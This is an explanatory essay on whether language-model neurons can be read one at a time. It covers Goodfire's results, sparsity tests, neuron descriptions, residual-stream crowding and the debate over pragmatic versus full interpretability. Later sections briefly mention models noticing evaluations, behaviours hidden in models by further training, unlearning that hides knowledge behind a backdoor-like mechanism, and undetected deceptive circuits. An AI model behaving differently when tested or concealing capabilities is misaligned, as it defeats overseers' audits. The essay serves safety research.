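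A loss of 2 would rise to about 2.06, and the probability the model typically gives the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. This change is small if it is spread evenly over all text, but the same average could come from one token in a hundred whose loss rises by 5.8, which would make the right answer there about 330 times less likely. Removing the bed neuron from an image network did this kind of concentrated damage to the youth hostel category. Tigges and colleagues describe the effects on the model's abilities as modest.

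The main challenge to this result is that it comes from one model. inneratom-ai applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and 17 were dense models, which use all their neurons for every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needs far more of them for each token.

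| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person would need almost 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to read the names of those 286,000 neurons at five seconds each, and that covers only a single token. Software can read faster, and many of the neurons probably do similar things, but a list this long is not yet an explanation that anyone could hold in mind or check.

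The same study found that Tigges and colleagues' figure of 7.8% for the active neurons kept in Goodfire's model was somewhat low, because they had left one expert, which is active for every token, untouched and uncounted. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough, so the neurons are still sparse.

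Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective because the router sorts the text first. If a router sends only cooking words to an expert, a neuron there that responds to "simmer" will look selective because it never receives legal or medical terms. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple grouping program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which word the token is, so the objection may not apply there.

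### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues also tested written descriptions of neurons. They first traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, and sorted its strong activations into "modes", each with its own function in the computation. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and described them in ordinary language.

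A second model, given only the description, judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy comparison, as in Borowski and colleagues' experiments with photographs, and a description can pass the test while being much too broad. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires strongly. Among a thousand ordinary passages, the judge would flag the right one and about 50 others.

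In the second, harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which increased the loss, then supplied activations that a model had guessed token by token from the description. For strong activations, the guesses undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. This test partly replaces a unit with a synthetic one, and is much stronger evidence than a plausible name. But the synthetic part is itself a language model reading a description. Unlike Olah's handwritten curve detectors, these descriptions don't specify the weights, only when a neuron fires.

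The agents also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that a description can apply to text outside the data it came from, at least at the top of a neuron's range. Geirhos and colleagues' theorem implies that a neuron's behavior at the top of its range alone guarantees little about its behavior in the rest. Tigges and colleagues argue that the rest matters less in practice, because most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

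### What a neuron adds to the stream

Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds the same list of numbers **w**, scaled up or down and perhaps with its sign reversed. Even if it fires in unrelated situations, it might make the same contribution each time.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the neuron might reasonably call it polysemantic. An automated description of when it fires did not mention the name.

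Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This would make connections between distant layers much easier to interpret.

The low figure depends on the J-lens, which they used to read a neuron's output. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the lens to identify the concepts a model could be about to put into words. It averages the effect of a small change at one layer on the model's later output, over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions give very noisy results that spoil the average, and they offer an improved version. A more basic limit is that the lens translates everything into words. If a neuron adds "John"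 together with something that has no word, such as a signal about sentence structure, the lens might show only "John". Counting pairs of unrelated concepts with the lens could therefore miss some of the mixing in the model's automatic processing.

Knowing what single neurons represent does not show where a model stores a fact. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented related concepts, which they find encouraging because it suggests that the fact is spread out but still readable. Explaining how the model recalls the fact requires showing how all these neurons' contributions add up to the answer.

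### Crowding in the residual stream

Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, which would reconcile it with readable neurons. The sizes of the two make this plausible. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers for each token. The model's 32 MLP blocks have 14,336 neurons each, so 458,752 neurons write into the same 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be at right angles to each other, so most neurons' outputs must overlap a little with many others.

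The overlap causes more interference as more neurons become active. Suppose each earlier neuron adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, and a later neuron's incoming weights also have length 1. An earlier neuron whose direction matches those weights contributes 1 to the later neuron's total, while an unrelated one contributes about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, with a random sign. If 100 unrelated neurons are active, their contributions typically add up to about 0.16, which is small compared with 1. If 10,000 are active at the same strength, they add up to about 1.6, enough to hide the matching neuron's contribution.

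This supports one of Linsefors's four reasons, that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Neurons that each represented several unrelated things would add more false signals to an already crowded residual stream. Her other reasons are that the residual stream needs compression much more, that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gain, and that a Goodfire method for dividing a model's weights into parts found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. Her claim covers well-trained models close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

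If she is right, researchers could label neurons one at a time without a sparse autoencoder, but they would still have trouble reading the connections. In InceptionV1, a weight links two known neurons. In a transformer, neurons are linked through the residual stream, and a small overlap between two of them might be part of a circuit or might exist only because many neurons share a limited space. Researchers can't tell which from the weights alone, so they have to test the connection on real text.

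### What a complete set of names would leave out

Accurate names for every neuron in a large model might not be enough to explain it, because combinations of neurons may also matter. Cammarata leaves open how much they do. For example, a model could represent a date by the pattern of activity over a dozen neurons that each respond to a broad range of years, and none of the dozen names would contain the date. Some evidence suggests that neurons can still serve as the parts of an explanation. As inneratom-ai note, Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful to what the model does. Tracing those circuits takes more than a list of names because they involve many neurons working together.

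Names for MLP neurons also leave out the attention heads, which control what information each token receives from earlier ones. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an explanation that includes attention heads, for a small OpenAI model trained with nearly all its weights forced to zero. In Python, quoted text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. The model has one neuron that responds to any quotation mark and another whose sign depends on which kind it is. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it makes the matching mark more likely.

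This explanation shows how the head selects the tokens it attends to, which the trace of "Aunt Sally" left unexplained, and every step can be checked against the weights. However, training models this way takes far more computing power for the same ability, so nobody builds large commercial models like this. In an ordinary model, the same sort of circuit would have to be found among billions of nonzero weights.

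The 2.9% figure is not enough reason to dismiss weak activations, because the damage from removing them may fall on rare kinds of text, which matter to an inspector looking for hidden behaviour. If a model behaves badly on one prompt in a million, removing everything responsible for that behaviour would not visibly change its average loss.

The last gap is that the explanations haven't been tested on some kinds of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) welcomes Goodfire's work but argues that its value depends on which texts the researchers used. It suggests trying harder texts, including invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, strings of random words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, developers' instructions to the model and attempts to get round its safeguards. It also proposes that an explanation should predict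 the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. By that standard, knowing that a cookery neuron fires in a recipe is of little use, but it could be very useful to know that the neuron also fires in a request for a chemical weapon and affects whether the model refuses.

### Ninety per cent or a hundredth of one per cent

Cammarata's essay drew both praise and sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarises the objections that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, who works at the non-profit Alignment Research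 Center, put the share of leading models' internal processing that researchers understand at under 0.01%, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% differ so much because they are fractions of different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose main role a person can name. Hilton is describing how much of the model's inner working anyone understands, which has no agreed unit, so his number is best read as "almost none". Both claims could be fair, because a person could name the main role of most neurons without knowing how they work together. Potts's objection is stronger against the essay than against the later paper by Tigges and colleagues, which tests its descriptions, although that paper covers a single model and comes from the same company.

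Hilton's own organisation has shown how far a network can be from understood even when it is tiny. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights. Some of them read a list of numbers one at a time and have to give the position of the second largest. For the list (0.3, 1.2, −0.5), the answer is the first position. At each step, the network updates its neurons' activations **h** from their previous values and the new number x:

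```
h ← ReLU(W h + v x)
```

After the last number, another table of weights turns **h** into a score for each position. A network with d neurons and a list of n numbers has d² + d + nd weights. With four neurons and three numbers, the network has 16 + 4 + 12 = 32 weights, and the researchers believed they more or less fully understood it. With 16 neurons and ten numbers, it has 256 + 16 + 160 = 432 weights, and they had not managed to understand it despite considerable effort.

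One demanding definition requires an explanation to let someone estimate how often the network is right by reasoning from its weights, about as accurately as they could by testing it on random lists with the same amount of computing. A person could describe what several of the 16 neurons do and still not meet this definition, because the estimate also requires knowing how the neurons' errors combine. The explanation of the curve circuit in InceptionV1 would not meet it either, since nobody has used it to calculate how often the network misses a curve in a photograph.

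Large networks may be an easier place to start than small ones, however, because their parts could be clearer. A network with 16 neurons has to use each of them for several purposes, whereas Cammarata found that neurons in larger vision networks covered narrower concepts. But a large model would also have far more parts, and the result for 432 weights suggests that clear parts don't necessarily make the whole easy to understand.

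### Useful parts or the whole mechanism

In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should stop aiming for near-complete reverse engineering. They had found their own progress toward it too slow, and sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler methods in practical tests such as detecting harmful requests. They proposed choosing problems that matter for safety, measuring success on tasks with a clear result, and starting with the simplest method that might work.

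One of their examples concerns models that notice when they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal representations associated with this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked whether the model behaved worse. They did not need to know how the model recognises a test. Nanda had made a similar case on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He called himself a convert to probes, which are simple classifiers, and asked for "a portfolio of different things" that each add some confidence.

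Neurons can already contribute to such a portfolio. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model by further training.

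The same study shows that explaining only a small part of a model can be enough to overturn a safety claim. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as knowledge useful for cyberattacks. A drop in the model's test score then seems to show that the knowledge is gone. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of the altered models with those of the originals. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, in some cases with a mechanism resembling a backdoor.

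Partial methods give much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong than that something is. An auditor who finds a deceptive circuit has learned something definite, but one who finds none may have looked in the wrong place, tested the wrong prompts or used a tool that can't detect that kind of computation. Barez and colleagues warn that "safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly". A developer who relies on the pragmatic approach can reasonably claim that a monitor catches a certain share of known problems and that several independent checks found nothing, but can't conclude from this that the model has no undiscovered harmful behaviour.

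That stronger claim is the main attraction of full understanding. As testingthewaters recalls, Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021 that reverse engineering might explain current safety problems, reveal new ones and even anticipate problems in models that do not exist yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied to the DeepMind researchers within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that understanding why a system fails is still the best way to fix it and to foresee new kinds of failure, and that work on sparse circuits was making real progress.

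Such an understanding could in principle overcome a limit of testing. If a model passes all of a million randomly chosen tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95% confidence. A model that answers a billion similar prompts a day could then fail about 3,000 times daily. The estimate also doesn't apply to prompts unlike those in the tests. The Alignment Research Center hopes that reasoning from a model's weights could one day give estimates for failures too rare to find by sampling, which is why it sets such a demanding standard for explanations, even of 432 weights.

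No explanation of a large model supports such an estimate, so for now a developer who cites interpretability as evidence of safety is citing partial results. Those results deserve more weight when the developer has tested them on new kinds of text, compared them with simpler methods and checked that the effect disappears in a random control. Research aimed at full understanding may take a long time to become useful, or may never do so, and the DeepMind researchers' strongest point is that companies are already releasing powerful models in the meantime.
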